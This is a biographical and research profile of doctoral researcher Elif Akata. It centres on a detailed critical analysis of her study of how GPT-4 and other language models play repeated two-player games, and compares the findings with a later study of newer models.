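# Elif Akata: career and research on the behaviour of large language models

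## Education, supervisors and affiliations

Elif Akata is a doctoral researcher in machine learning and cognitive science at Helmholtz Munich, a German centre for health research, and at the University of Tübingen. She studies how large language models (LLMs) behave. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a prompt. Her main work so far is *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, in which several LLMs played simple games with each other and with people. The models scored well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games where the players have to coordinate. Akata has also co-authored papers on visual reasoning in AI models and on Centaur, a model of human behaviour.

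This work belongs to machine psychology, the study of AI systems using experiments and other methods from psychology. In a typical experiment, a researcher prompts a model with a task like those psychologists give people, then changes one feature of the task, asks again, and looks for a pattern in the answers. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) made the general case for studying LLMs this way.

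Eric Schulz, a co-author of that paper and now one of Akata's supervisors, explained the reasoning in Helmholtz Munich's interview *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*. He said that nobody can understand these models just by looking at their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so he studies what they do. He also said that his biggest challenge was convincing people that the field is serious, since many doubt that psychological methods apply to AI. That doubt is reasonable, because psychologists developed their tests on people, and a model may pass or fail one for reasons that no person would have. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort in such studies rewording the task and checking that the result holds.

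Akata's papers also involve vision language models and fine-tuning. A vision language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text, so a researcher can ask it about a picture. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlike a purely behavioural experiment, it changes the model, so a researcher can check whether the extra training removes a weakness.

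### Degrees and early research posts

The fullest account of Akata's career is a CV that seems to date from early 2025, because the repeated-games article is still "pending acceptance" in it and the journal accepted the article on 12 March of that year. There Akata gives these degrees and posts:

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 – Sep 2019 | Saarland University | BSc in computer science | |
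| May 2017 – Apr 2019 | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Student research assistant | Eva Darulova |
| Oct 2019 – Feb 2022 | University of Tübingen | MSc in computer science | |
| Sep 2020 – Nov 2020 | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | Research assistant | Katherine Kuchenbecker |
| Oct 2021 – Sep 2022 | Tübingen AI Center | Research assistant | Matthias Bethge |
| Oct 2022 – Feb 2024 | Tübingen AI Center and University of Tübingen | Doctoral researcher | Seong Joon Oh |
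| Since Mar 2024 | Helmholtz Munich | Doctoral researcher | Eric Schulz and Matthias Bethge |

Akata's first research post was in Darulova's group, which worked on program analysis and verification, meaning methods for proving that software does what its author intended. Akata stayed for two years of the bachelor's degree. The post with Kuchenbecker lasted three months. Kuchenbecker's department studies haptics, the sense of touch, at an institute where researchers work on touch sensing for robots and on physical contact between robots and people.

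Bethge's laboratory was the first Akata worked in that combined the study of minds and machines. Bethge is professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at Tübingen, according to Bethge Lab's *Language Model Agents*, and directs the Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Akata joined the laboratory a few months before finishing her master's degree and stayed until she began her doctorate. Of all the people in the table, Bethge has had the longest connection with her work. He co-authored all three papers in her CV and a fourth, from July 2025, on fine-tuning vision language models.

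### The doctorate and the change of supervisor

Akata began a doctorate at Tübingen in October 2022 as a member of the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral school. Akata's first supervisor was Seong Joon Oh, then a professor at the Tübingen AI Center. Oh works on trustworthy machine learning, the study of models that people can explain, that keep working when the input differs from the training data, and that give a usable measure of their own uncertainty.

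Akata's interests at that point suited Oh's group, Scalable Trustworthy AI. In a profile from her first year there, she wrote that she wanted to understand the abstractions that humans and neural networks form in visual representations. She hoped to use them to make models more robust and improve how people interact with computers. She didn't mention language models or games. Her research subject had changed by 26 May 2023, when the first version of the games study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), went online. This was less than eight months into her doctorate and well before she changed supervisors.

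Akata moved away from computer vision gradually. In July 2023 Akata attended a computer vision summer school in Sicily, and in the same year was a teaching assistant for a master's course at Tübingen on trustworthy machine learning. Akata also returned to vision later, in the papers on visual reasoning. Akata's research has compared people and networks throughout, an interest already present in the first-year profile. The main difference is that the newer work looks at what a model does in a task, while the profile was about what a network represents internally.

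Sources differ on who supervised Akata's doctorate. The CV lists Oh as supervisor until February 2024, and Schulz and Bethge from March 2024. More recently, Akata has named only Schulz and Bethge for the whole period since October 2022, with Helmholtz Munich and Tübingen as the institutions. The CV is more reliable, because Scalable Trustworthy AI lists Akata among its alumni as a former PhD student, and Schulz did not join Helmholtz Munich until December 2023, according to Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Eric Schulz*. The more recent account presumably just gives the current advisers and the start date of the degree.

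Akata does not seem to have said publicly why she moved. Her supervisor Oh also left, for KAIST, a university in South Korea, but he seems to have gone too late to explain her move. He completed a doctorate in 2018, then spent three and a half years at the research laboratory of the internet company Naver and four years in Tübingen, so he probably moved to Korea in about 2025 or later. Akata already knew Schulz's work at first hand, as he was the last author of the 2023 preprint, a position that by convention goes to the senior researcher on a project. She joined his institute three months after he took it over. Oh remained a co-author on the published article.

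Schulz took a first degree in psychology in Berlin, then master's degrees in cognitive science, statistics and computer science, and a doctorate at University College London on how people learn functions and generalise from them. After two years at Harvard, he led a Max Planck research group in Tübingen from 2019 to 2023. He now directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich and is also Professor of Machine Psychology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to Helmholtz Munich's *Human-Centered AI*, the institute's researchers do two kinds of work. They study people in rich interactive environments, using machine learning to analyse the behaviour, and they run cognitive experiments on machines. Among Akata's papers, Centaur is an example of the first kind and the games study is an example of the second.

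Elif Akata is easy to confuse with Zeynep Akata, who belongs to the same circle. Zeynep Akata is a professor at TUM, directs the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich, and works on algorithms whose decisions people can follow, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Zeynep Akata*. She, not Elif Akata, is a co-author of *Machine Psychology*. The Helmholtz Munich interview mistakenly ends with a career summary under Schulz's name that matches Zeynep Akata's career, including her 2014 doctorate from Grenoble.

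### The link to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics

Schulz's earlier group, Computational Principles of Intelligence, was part of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Its members built formal theories of how people generalise from little data, explore efficiently and find approximate solutions to hard problems. They used interactive games and online experiments, as they explain in the institute's *Information processing in the brain*. Having LLMs play games is a small extension of this method. It is unclear whether Akata was ever a member of the group, because the records conflict.

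Akata's CV lists no post at the Max Planck institute. The 2023 preprint lists Akata, Oh and Bethge at the University of Tübingen, and Lion Schulz, Julian Coda-Forno and Eric Schulz at the Max Planck institute. The paper's entry in the Max Planck Society's repository lists only the last three as Max Planck authors.

In the 2025 journal version, Akata and colleagues revised the affiliations and listed Akata under Helmholtz Munich, the Max Planck institute and the University of Tübingen. No other author has all three. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Computational Principles of Intelligence Alumni* lists her as a former group member, without a role or dates. Helmholtz Munich's press release on the study, *AI Meets Game Theory*, calls her an "alumna" of the institute. The group also lists two of her 2025 papers in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Publications*,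 but this is weak evidence of her own affiliation, since Eric Schulz is an author of both.

The link appears to be real. The article, the institute itself and Akata's next employer all report it, and the only evidence against it is its omission from a CV. The institute's alumni list also includes several of her co-authors, among them Coda-Forno from the games study, Luca Schulze Buschoff from the work on visual reasoning and Marcel Binz, the Centaur paper's first author.

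The nature of Akata's affiliation is harder to establish. Her CV lists no paid post at the institute, and it probably would if she had held one, since it includes even the three-month assistantship of 2020. She was most likely an affiliated doctoral student in Schulz's group who joined after the May 2023 preprint, while Oh remained her formal supervisor. She may have joined before Schulz left for Munich that December, but this is uncertain because members of the group were still using the Max Planck address on papers in 2025.

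### Talks and current position

Most of Akata's invitations to speak have come from outside computer science. In June 2024 she gave a talk to the experimental psychology department at University College London and another at a London School of Economics workshop on generative AI in social science research. That August she attended the Brains, Minds and Machines summer course, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs at Woods Hole. The Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, announced a talk by Akata for 17 November 2025. In the announcement, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, the organisers described her research focus as the behaviour of LLMs as social, collaborative agents and the design of systems that communicate well with people and with each other, a description that reflects little of her first-year interest in visual representations.

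Akata appears, from public evidence, to be still working on her doctorate. Helmholtz Munich called her a doctoral candidate in the 2025 press release, and in November 2025 she described herself on the social network Bluesky as a "PhD student in machine learning & cognitive science in Munich & Tübingen". She still described herself as a PhD student in June 2026, but that description may be out of date, because the latest news she had posted alongside it was from July 2025, when the Centaur paper came out in *Nature*. There is no sign of a completed thesis or a new post, but the doctorate passed the four-year mark in October 2026, so either could have come since June without leaving much of a public record yet.

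## The study of language models in repeated games

In the May 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) played short games against each other and against simple hand-written strategies. The journal article, published two years later, added Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 and an experiment in which 195 people played against GPT-4. All five models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results describe an early generation of LLMs.

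According to the contribution statement in the journal version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata conceived the experiments with Lion Schulz and Eric Schulz, conducted them, analysed the results with Eric Schulz, and wrote the manuscript with both. Bethge and Coda-Forno gave input on the analysis, and Bethge and Oh gave input on the writing. Akata is the corresponding author and hosts the code and data on GitHub.

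The study applies behavioural game theory to language models. This field uses experiments to study how players actually choose in strategic situations, rather than how ideally rational players would. Akata and colleagues used repeated games, in which the same players play several rounds and see the earlier results. Repetition lets players reward or punish each other's earlier choices and settle into habits such as taking turns.

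### How the games worked

Every game had two players with two options each. The researchers turned the payoff table into sentences stating how many points each player would win for each combination of choices. They called the options J and F so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the answer. The prompt stated that the game would last ten rounds. After each round, the researchers added both players' choices and scores to the prompt and asked again. They did not train the models between rounds, so the models could learn about an opponent only from this written history.

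The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0, so that a model always gave its most probable answer. A repeat of the same game should therefore go nearly the same way, so each pairing in the detailed results below amounts to one game rather than an average over many. The researchers also limited each answer to one token, a single letter, which left the model no room to reason in writing before it chose.

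Akata and colleagues tried several smaller open models, including Falcon and smaller versions of Llama 2, but dropped them because they picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

### Scores across six families of games

The first experiment covered 1,224 games in six families. A model's score was the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always played in its favour.

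| Family | What defines it | Games | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | Both players do best at the same outcome | 324 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate | 63 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing properly | 171 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No choice is always best and play need not settle | 162 | 0.806 |
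| Biased | Matching pays, but the players prefer different options | 396 | 0.798 |
| Second best | Both do better by jointly taking their second-best option | 108 | 0.763 |

GPT-4 scored 0.854 overall, ahead of text-davinci-003 (0.839), Claude 2 (0.814), text-davinci-002 (0.730) and Llama 2 (0.697). The two davinci models are older OpenAI models.

The figure of 1,224 games seems to be left over from the preprint. Three models make nine pairings, counting who is player 1, and nine pairings of 136 games each make 1,224. Five models make 25 pairings, which would be 3,400 games. This looks like a reporting error and gives no reason to doubt the scores.

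The scores are hard to compare between families of games because the highest realistic score differs. In a win–win game, both players can score 1. In the version of the Battle of the Sexes described below, two players who took turns perfectly would each score only 0.85, since neither can have its favourite outcome every time. The gap between GPT-4's scores of 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.798 in biased games is therefore weak evidence that it was good at self-interest and bad at coordination. The closer study of one game from each family is more informative.

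### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. In the version Akata and colleagues used, players got 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing.

The main test used a hand-written opponent that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, got nothing, and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It finished with 90 points and its opponent with 10. The table compares this result with two alternatives, calculated from the payoffs:

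| GPT-4's play | GPT-4 | Opponent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects from round 2 onwards (what happened) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Defects in round 2, then cooperates | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Cooperates throughout | 72 | 82 | 154 |

Refusing to forgive gave the pair 54 fewer points than steady cooperation would have, but it gave GPT-4 18 more. It was also consistent with standard theory. In the last round a player has no future cooperation to protect, so defecting earns more points. Both players know this, so nothing they do in round 9 can change round 10, and defecting earns more in round 9 as well. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Constant defection is therefore the equilibrium when both players know the number of rounds, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Akata and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the loss is in the joint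 payoff. "Unforgiving" is a fair description of GPT-4's play here if it isn't taken to mean that GPT-4 made a mistake.

The paper also calls the play selfish, which seems less accurate. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-4 never defected and earned 80 points, when constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated in all ten rounds against Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and a copy of itself. Claude 2 was much closer to selfish, since it defected in nine of ten rounds against the opponent that always cooperated and earned 98 points.

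GPT-4's play was closer to what economists call Grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. People often depart from game theory. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robot opponents, points out that some people cooperate even in a single-round dilemma, while many always defect in open-ended games where Grim trigger could sustain cooperation.

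There is also little sign that GPT-4 reached the equilibrium by reasoning. In further tests, it did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked any mechanism for backward induction.

Other studies of the same generation of models found more mixed results. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 cooperated in some single-round dilemmas, for instance when the prompt described a game among friends. So GPT-4's play could depend a good deal on how a researcher described the situation.

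As a check, Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options, expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, added two cover stories, stated explicit goals and ran longer games. The rate of joint cooperation with an opponent that defects once and then cooperates stayed at or below 0.1 in all but two combinations of labels and units, both of which used coins. When the researchers told GPT-4 outright that the opponent would play this way, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns 95 points, the most any player can earn against that opponent.

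GPT-4 did forgive when the researchers added a statement to the prompt that others sometimes make mistakes. They tried this because experiments had shown that people forgive more readily when they know this. In the preprint, GPT-4 started cooperating again from round 3. By the table above, that would lower its own score by 16 points and raise the pair's combined score by 48.

### The Battle of the Sexes

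In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. If both choose football, player 1 gets 10 points and player 2 gets 7. If both choose ballet, player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

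People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote an opponent that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds, so the players matched in only five, which gave GPT-4 50 points and the opponent 35. If GPT-4 had alternated in step, each would have had 85 (five rounds at 10 and five at 7). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4's choices had hurt its opponent but raised its own score, whereas here they lowered both scores. Akata and colleagues call this a behavioural flaw.

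GPT-4 sometimes gave way. As player 1, whose preferred option was football, it switched to ballet in six out of ten rounds against an opponent that always chose ballet. As player 2, whose preferred option was ballet, it never switched to football against an opponent that always chose football, so both players scored zero for the whole game. It is unclear why the role mattered, since the two roles mirror each other.

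GPT-4 still chose its favourite every time against the alternating opponent when the researchers changed the labels or units. It also did not alternate when they presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project. They then changed the payoffs step by step until ballet became the better option for GPT-4. It switched from always choosing football to always choosing ballet, but still did not alternate.

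To test whether GPT-4 had detected the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's next move while it was playing, and its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same game as one between two other players, its predictions were correct from round 3. GPT-4 could therefore predict the alternation, but did not use the prediction when choosing its own moves.

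Other researchers have found the same gap in a different model. *Position* (2024), a paper on tests of how well LLMs understand other agents, distinguishes predicting a partner's moves from acting well on those predictions. In its Battle of the Sexes experiments, Mistral Large 2 played against partners who always made the same choice. It predicted about 94% of their moves correctly but still fell well short of the best possible play.

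### Social chain-of-thought prompting

The prediction result led Akata and colleagues to a remedy they called social chain-of-thought (SCoT), a prompting method in which the model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. It adapts ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also draws on training programmes for autistic children in which children imagine different actions and their outcomes.

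With SCoT, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. As player 1, it matched the alternating opponent in eight rounds out of ten and earned 71 points, up from 50. The gain was even larger against the opponent that always chose football. As player 2, GPT-4 went from never matching that opponent to matching it every time.

SCoT did not always help, however. As player 2 against the alternating opponent, GPT-4 with SCoT matched in only three rounds out of ten, down from five without SCoT. When two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT played each other, they matched in all ten rounds, but they always chose player 1's favourite instead of taking turns, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70. Taking turns would have given the same total, divided more evenly.

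Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyses SCoT theoretically as one-step reasoning, in which a player predicts the other player's next move and picks the best reply. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions, players who reason this way eventually settle close to an equilibrium of the single round. They should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rounds. This fits both games. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply is to match the predicted move, so a correct prediction is enough to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply within a round is to defect, whatever move the player predicts.

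It is harder to tell whether the social part of SCoT matters. Plain GPT-4 had to answer with one letter, so SCoT gave it a chance to reason as well as an instruction to think about the other player. A comparison with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting would separate the two effects. *Position* includes one for Mistral Large 2, playing against partners who responded to its earlier moves. Ordinary chain-of-thought cut the model's average shortfall in the Battle of the Sexes from 2.17 points a round to 0.22, but made almost no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kang's account predicts the same pattern for SCoT, so much of SCoT's benefit may come from reasoning of any kind before choosing.

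### The experiment with people

Akata and colleagues then tested SCoT on 195 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of each game, in random order, for a small bonus based on points. The researchers told participants that the opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4, with SCoT for one group and without it for the other. After each game, participants guessed which kind of opponent they had faced.

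In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher when GPT-4 used SCoT (regression estimate β = 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players chose the same option more often (β = 0.33). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, SCoT made no clear difference to people's scores (β = 0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51), though joint cooperation rose slightly (β = 0.24). The benefit in the Battle of the Sexes is the study's best evidence for SCoT because it comes from many games with real people rather than single games against a fixed program.

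The participants were also more likely to think that GPT-4 was human when it used SCoT (β = 0.54). The published statistics for this contain an error, because the confidence interval (0.05 to 0.42) does not include the estimate. The page proof has the same figures. The interval was probably copied by mistake from the result for joint cooperation, which has the same interval and an estimate that falls within it. Based on the reported test statistic (z = 8.31), the interval should be about 0.41 to 0.67.

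That test statistic also looks too large. Each participant made two guesses, for a total of about 390. With that many guesses, a standard logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no answers, would give a z below 3 for an effect of this size. A value above 8 is roughly what ten times as many guesses would give, so the analysis may have counted each guess once for every round of the game. If it did, a better interval would be roughly 0.14 to 0.94. The effect would still be positive, but much less certain than the article suggests. Rerunning the regression on the public data would show whether the guesses were overcounted.

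### Limits of the design

Akata and colleagues list several limits of their study. They studied only games with two players and two options, and they suggest studying trust games with a wider range of choices and games in which a group shares a resource. Their human participants played only two of the games. They also mainly used games of known length, and both the best strategy and people's behaviour can be quite different when the end is uncertain.

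The known length matters most for the Prisoner's Dilemma result. When players know when the game will end, in theory they should defect, so it is hard to tell an unforgiving model from one that is trying to maximise its points. An open-ended game is a better test of forgiveness, because a pair that resumes cooperating can gain from it for as long as the game lasts. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, later used that design with 126 people and a much newer model, GPT-5.2. They found that people cooperated with the model at a high rate, which was at first similar to the rate between people.

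## Akata's public statements and tests on newer models

Akata has said little in public in her own name. Her fullest comments are in the press release that Helmholtz Munich published with the games article in May 2025, which quotes her three times. Elsewhere she has described her aims only in general terms, such as designing AI systems that adapt and communicate well in changing environments. She has mostly used Bluesky to post short announcements of papers. The Hertie School advertised her November 2025 talk with the article's abstract, which six authors wrote jointly.

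The press release also quotes Eric Schulz, whose statements are easy to confuse with Akata's. He said that the AI seemed "almost too rational for its own good" and struggled to see the bigger picture of trust and compromise. This is hard to reconcile with the article, in which he and his co-authors suggest that GPT-4 may have lacked the ability to plan ahead.

### Acting "much more human"

Akata said that GPT-4's behaviour "felt much more human" with SCoT prompting.

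There is some support for this. With SCoT, GPT-4 began to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes, as people often do, and participants were more likely to guess that it was human. The effect on their guesses may not be large, though. If the published estimate of 0.54 is in log-odds, the usual unit for this kind of regression, SCoT multiplied the odds of a "human" guess by about 1.7. For example, if 40% of guesses about plain GPT-4 were "human", the figure with SCoT would be about 53%. Correcting the apparent error in the statistics seems to widen the interval around that figure, to between 43% and 63%.

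People earned more points with SCoT in the Battle of the Sexes, so they may have guessed that their partner was human because it was helpful rather than because it played like a human.

A better test would compare the model's choices with those of people in the same games. Akata and colleagues did not have people play each other, so they relied on earlier research to describe human play. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* and concluded that LLMs can reproduce human cooperation. However, they studied how well models simulate people, not whether SCoT makes a model more human. "More human" therefore seems a fair description of the games study, but "much more" is an impression, since the study did not measure how much more human the model became.

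### Whether participants could tell

Akata added that "human participants often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". The obvious way to check this is to look at how many participants in each group guessed "human". *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* shows these proportions only as bars in a chart, and its text reports the difference between the groups without percentages. The exact figures should be in the participant data, which Akata and colleagues made public.

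Even exact figures would show only how often participants guessed wrong, not how well they could distinguish people from AI, because nobody in the study played against a real person. Suppose participants guessed "human" 40% of the time. If they would also have guessed "human" 40% of the time when playing real people, they couldn't tell the difference, but if they would have done so 80% of the time, they could tell quite well.

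Wrong guesses are also unsurprising. Participants knew that the opponent might be a person or an AI, so someone with no idea would guess "human" about half the time. They had little evidence to judge by, since they exchanged no messages and saw only ten rounds of choices and scores in each game. They did learn something from how the opponent played, because their guesses differed between the two versions of GPT-4.

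So participants probably did often guess wrong. But the study did not test whether GPT-4 could pass for a person in conversation, and the statement is not evidence that it could.

### Support for patients

In a third statement, about applications, Akata described an AI that could encourage a patient to stay on medication, support someone through anxiety or guide a conversation about difficult choices, and said, "That's where this kind of research is headed." Helmholtz Munich went further in the press release, writing that the findings lay the groundwork for more human-centred AI, particularly in healthcare.

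Akata's statement is best read as a hope about where the research might lead, because the study involved no patients and no health task. Its participants, who were 27 years old on average, chose between two options for up to £2 in bonus pay. The article's discussion does not mention healthcare either. It makes the more modest practical suggestion that developers could build a prompt like SCoT into LLMs to improve their interactions with people.

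The result also may not carry over directly. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player does well by predicting the other player's choice and matching it, but going along with a patient who is about to stop taking a necessary drug is the wrong response. A model would have to know when to disagree and how to do so without losing the patient's trust, and these games don't test either ability.

### Alignment and AI risk

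In the discussion section of the article *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and the other authors write that there is still substantial ground to cover before LLMs become "truly social and well-aligned machines". The first version, from May 2023, has nearly the same wording. The view is shared by all the authors, though Akata was one of the three who wrote the manuscript.

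In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. The authors use the word more loosely, to describe a model that cooperates and coordinates with its partner. They point out that developers train LLMs to be benevolent assistants, yet GPT-4's play was "selfish and uncoordinated".

The two meanings can conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 earned 18 points more by not forgiving a defection than it would have by cooperating throughout. A user it was playing for might be happy with that, and would call the model aligned. The basic prompt stated the payoffs but not whose interests GPT-4 should serve, so it is hard to call its choice a failure of alignment in the usual sense. GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes is a clearer failure, because its inflexibility lost both players points.

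Akata does not seem to have made any public statement on AI risk, regulation or catastrophic outcomes. The remark on alignment concerns how models play simple games, so it does not show her views on these subjects.

### Cooperation in newer models

All of these statements rest on models from 2022 and 2023. The most useful comparison with newer models is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. It covers 51,906 trials, each a complete game, usually of ten rounds. The games include trust games and games in which a group shares a resource, both of which Akata and colleagues had suggested as next steps.

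Affonso borrowed the 2025 article's prompt structure and its payoffs for the Battle of the Sexes, but the study is not a direct replication. It used different payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, set the temperature to 1 instead of 0, and let the models write out their reasoning before choosing. It also tested none of the five models from the 2025 article.

The main result is that cooperation varied enormously, from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages over ten games, of which only four are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the results for six models, all in per cent:

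| Model | Overall cooperation | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

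The overall rates are not quite comparable. Sixteen mostly smaller models played against each other and against fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The nine larger models, which include all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each. Most models cooperate more when their opponents do, so the choice of opponents affects the overall rates. Opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 50% of the time for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose overall rate was 39.8%. Part of this difference results from how the models themselves played, since some strategies reward cooperation. Still, the rates after an opponent cooperated are a better comparison, and they are closer together, at 92.8% for Opus 4.6 and 68.5% for Haiku 4.5.

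Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does. This seems right for Anthropic, whose four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. The developer is a less helpful predictor for OpenAI, whose models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and for Google, whose models ranged from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models. That comparison starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Among the Mini models alone, the fall was still very large, from 50.3% to 6.3%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so there is no general decline at OpenAI. Affonso mistakenly writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By these figures, the defection rate would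 roughly double, from 49.7% to 93.7%.

Some of the newer models cooperate most of the time and others almost never do, so the results don't support a general claim that LLMs are selfish in such games.

### Forgiveness and the final round

In the 2025 article, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. Affonso measured forgiveness as how often a model cooperated immediately after its opponent defected, and the rate was below 10% for most models. He calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because their rates were below 3%.

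Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the strategy GPT-4's play resembled, both score zero on Affonso's measure because they always defect right after the opponent defects. Grim trigger then never cooperates again, while tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, cooperates again as soon as the opponent does. A low score therefore cannot show that a model would keep defecting after the opponent returns to cooperation. GPT-4.1 also scored below 3%, yet Affonso classes it with the more forgiving models.

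A closer test would use an opponent that defects once and then cooperates. One of Affonso's fixed strategies is similar, defecting in round 1 and then copying the model's previous move. Affonso charts each model's average cooperation rate against this opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that never cooperated after the first defection would cooperate in at most one round out of ten, so an average above 10% would show that the model resumed cooperation at least some of the time.

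The evidence is better on the final round, where GPT-4 had not changed its behaviour but at least some newer models do. In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, and GPT-4.1's cooperation fell almost as sharply.

Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its behaviour towards the end of the game, and cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20%. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, and notes that their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Akata and colleagues had suggested that the same lack of change in GPT-4 might be because it could not reason backwards from the end. Behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Affonso accepts that the Claude models may just not be inclined to apply such reasoning. One test would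 be to ask a model what a player who only wanted points would do in the last round. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, inability would be an unlikely explanation.

### Coordination and turn-taking

It is less clear whether newer models still fail to take turns. Affonso found that the models differed much less in coordination than in cooperation, with coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. The rate is the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, averaged over six games, two of which are versions of the Battle of the Sexes.

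The average is a poor measure of turn-taking because it includes other games. One is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so good players match only about half the time. Another is the stag hunt, in which two players count as coordinated even if they both choose the safe but worse option. A model that always chose its preferred option in the Battle of the Sexes could still get a respectable average from the other games.

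The models Affonso tested played the Battle of the Sexes against an opponent that alternated between the options, the test GPT-4 failed. The paper doesn't report a separate result for this test, but anyone could check it in the public dataset.

The study also offers some evidence on whether reasoning before a choice helps, as it did with SCoT. Affonso tested two models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Cooperation hardly changed, from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The test is weak, though, because the versions without a thinking mode could also write out some reasoning, whereas plain GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter.

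A direct replication would test newer models with the original payoffs and opponents, once allowing only one-letter answers and once letting the models reason first. It would also be cheap, since Affonso's whole study cost $1,950 and a game with Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model, cost about 15 cents.

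## Joint work on visual reasoning and the Centaur model

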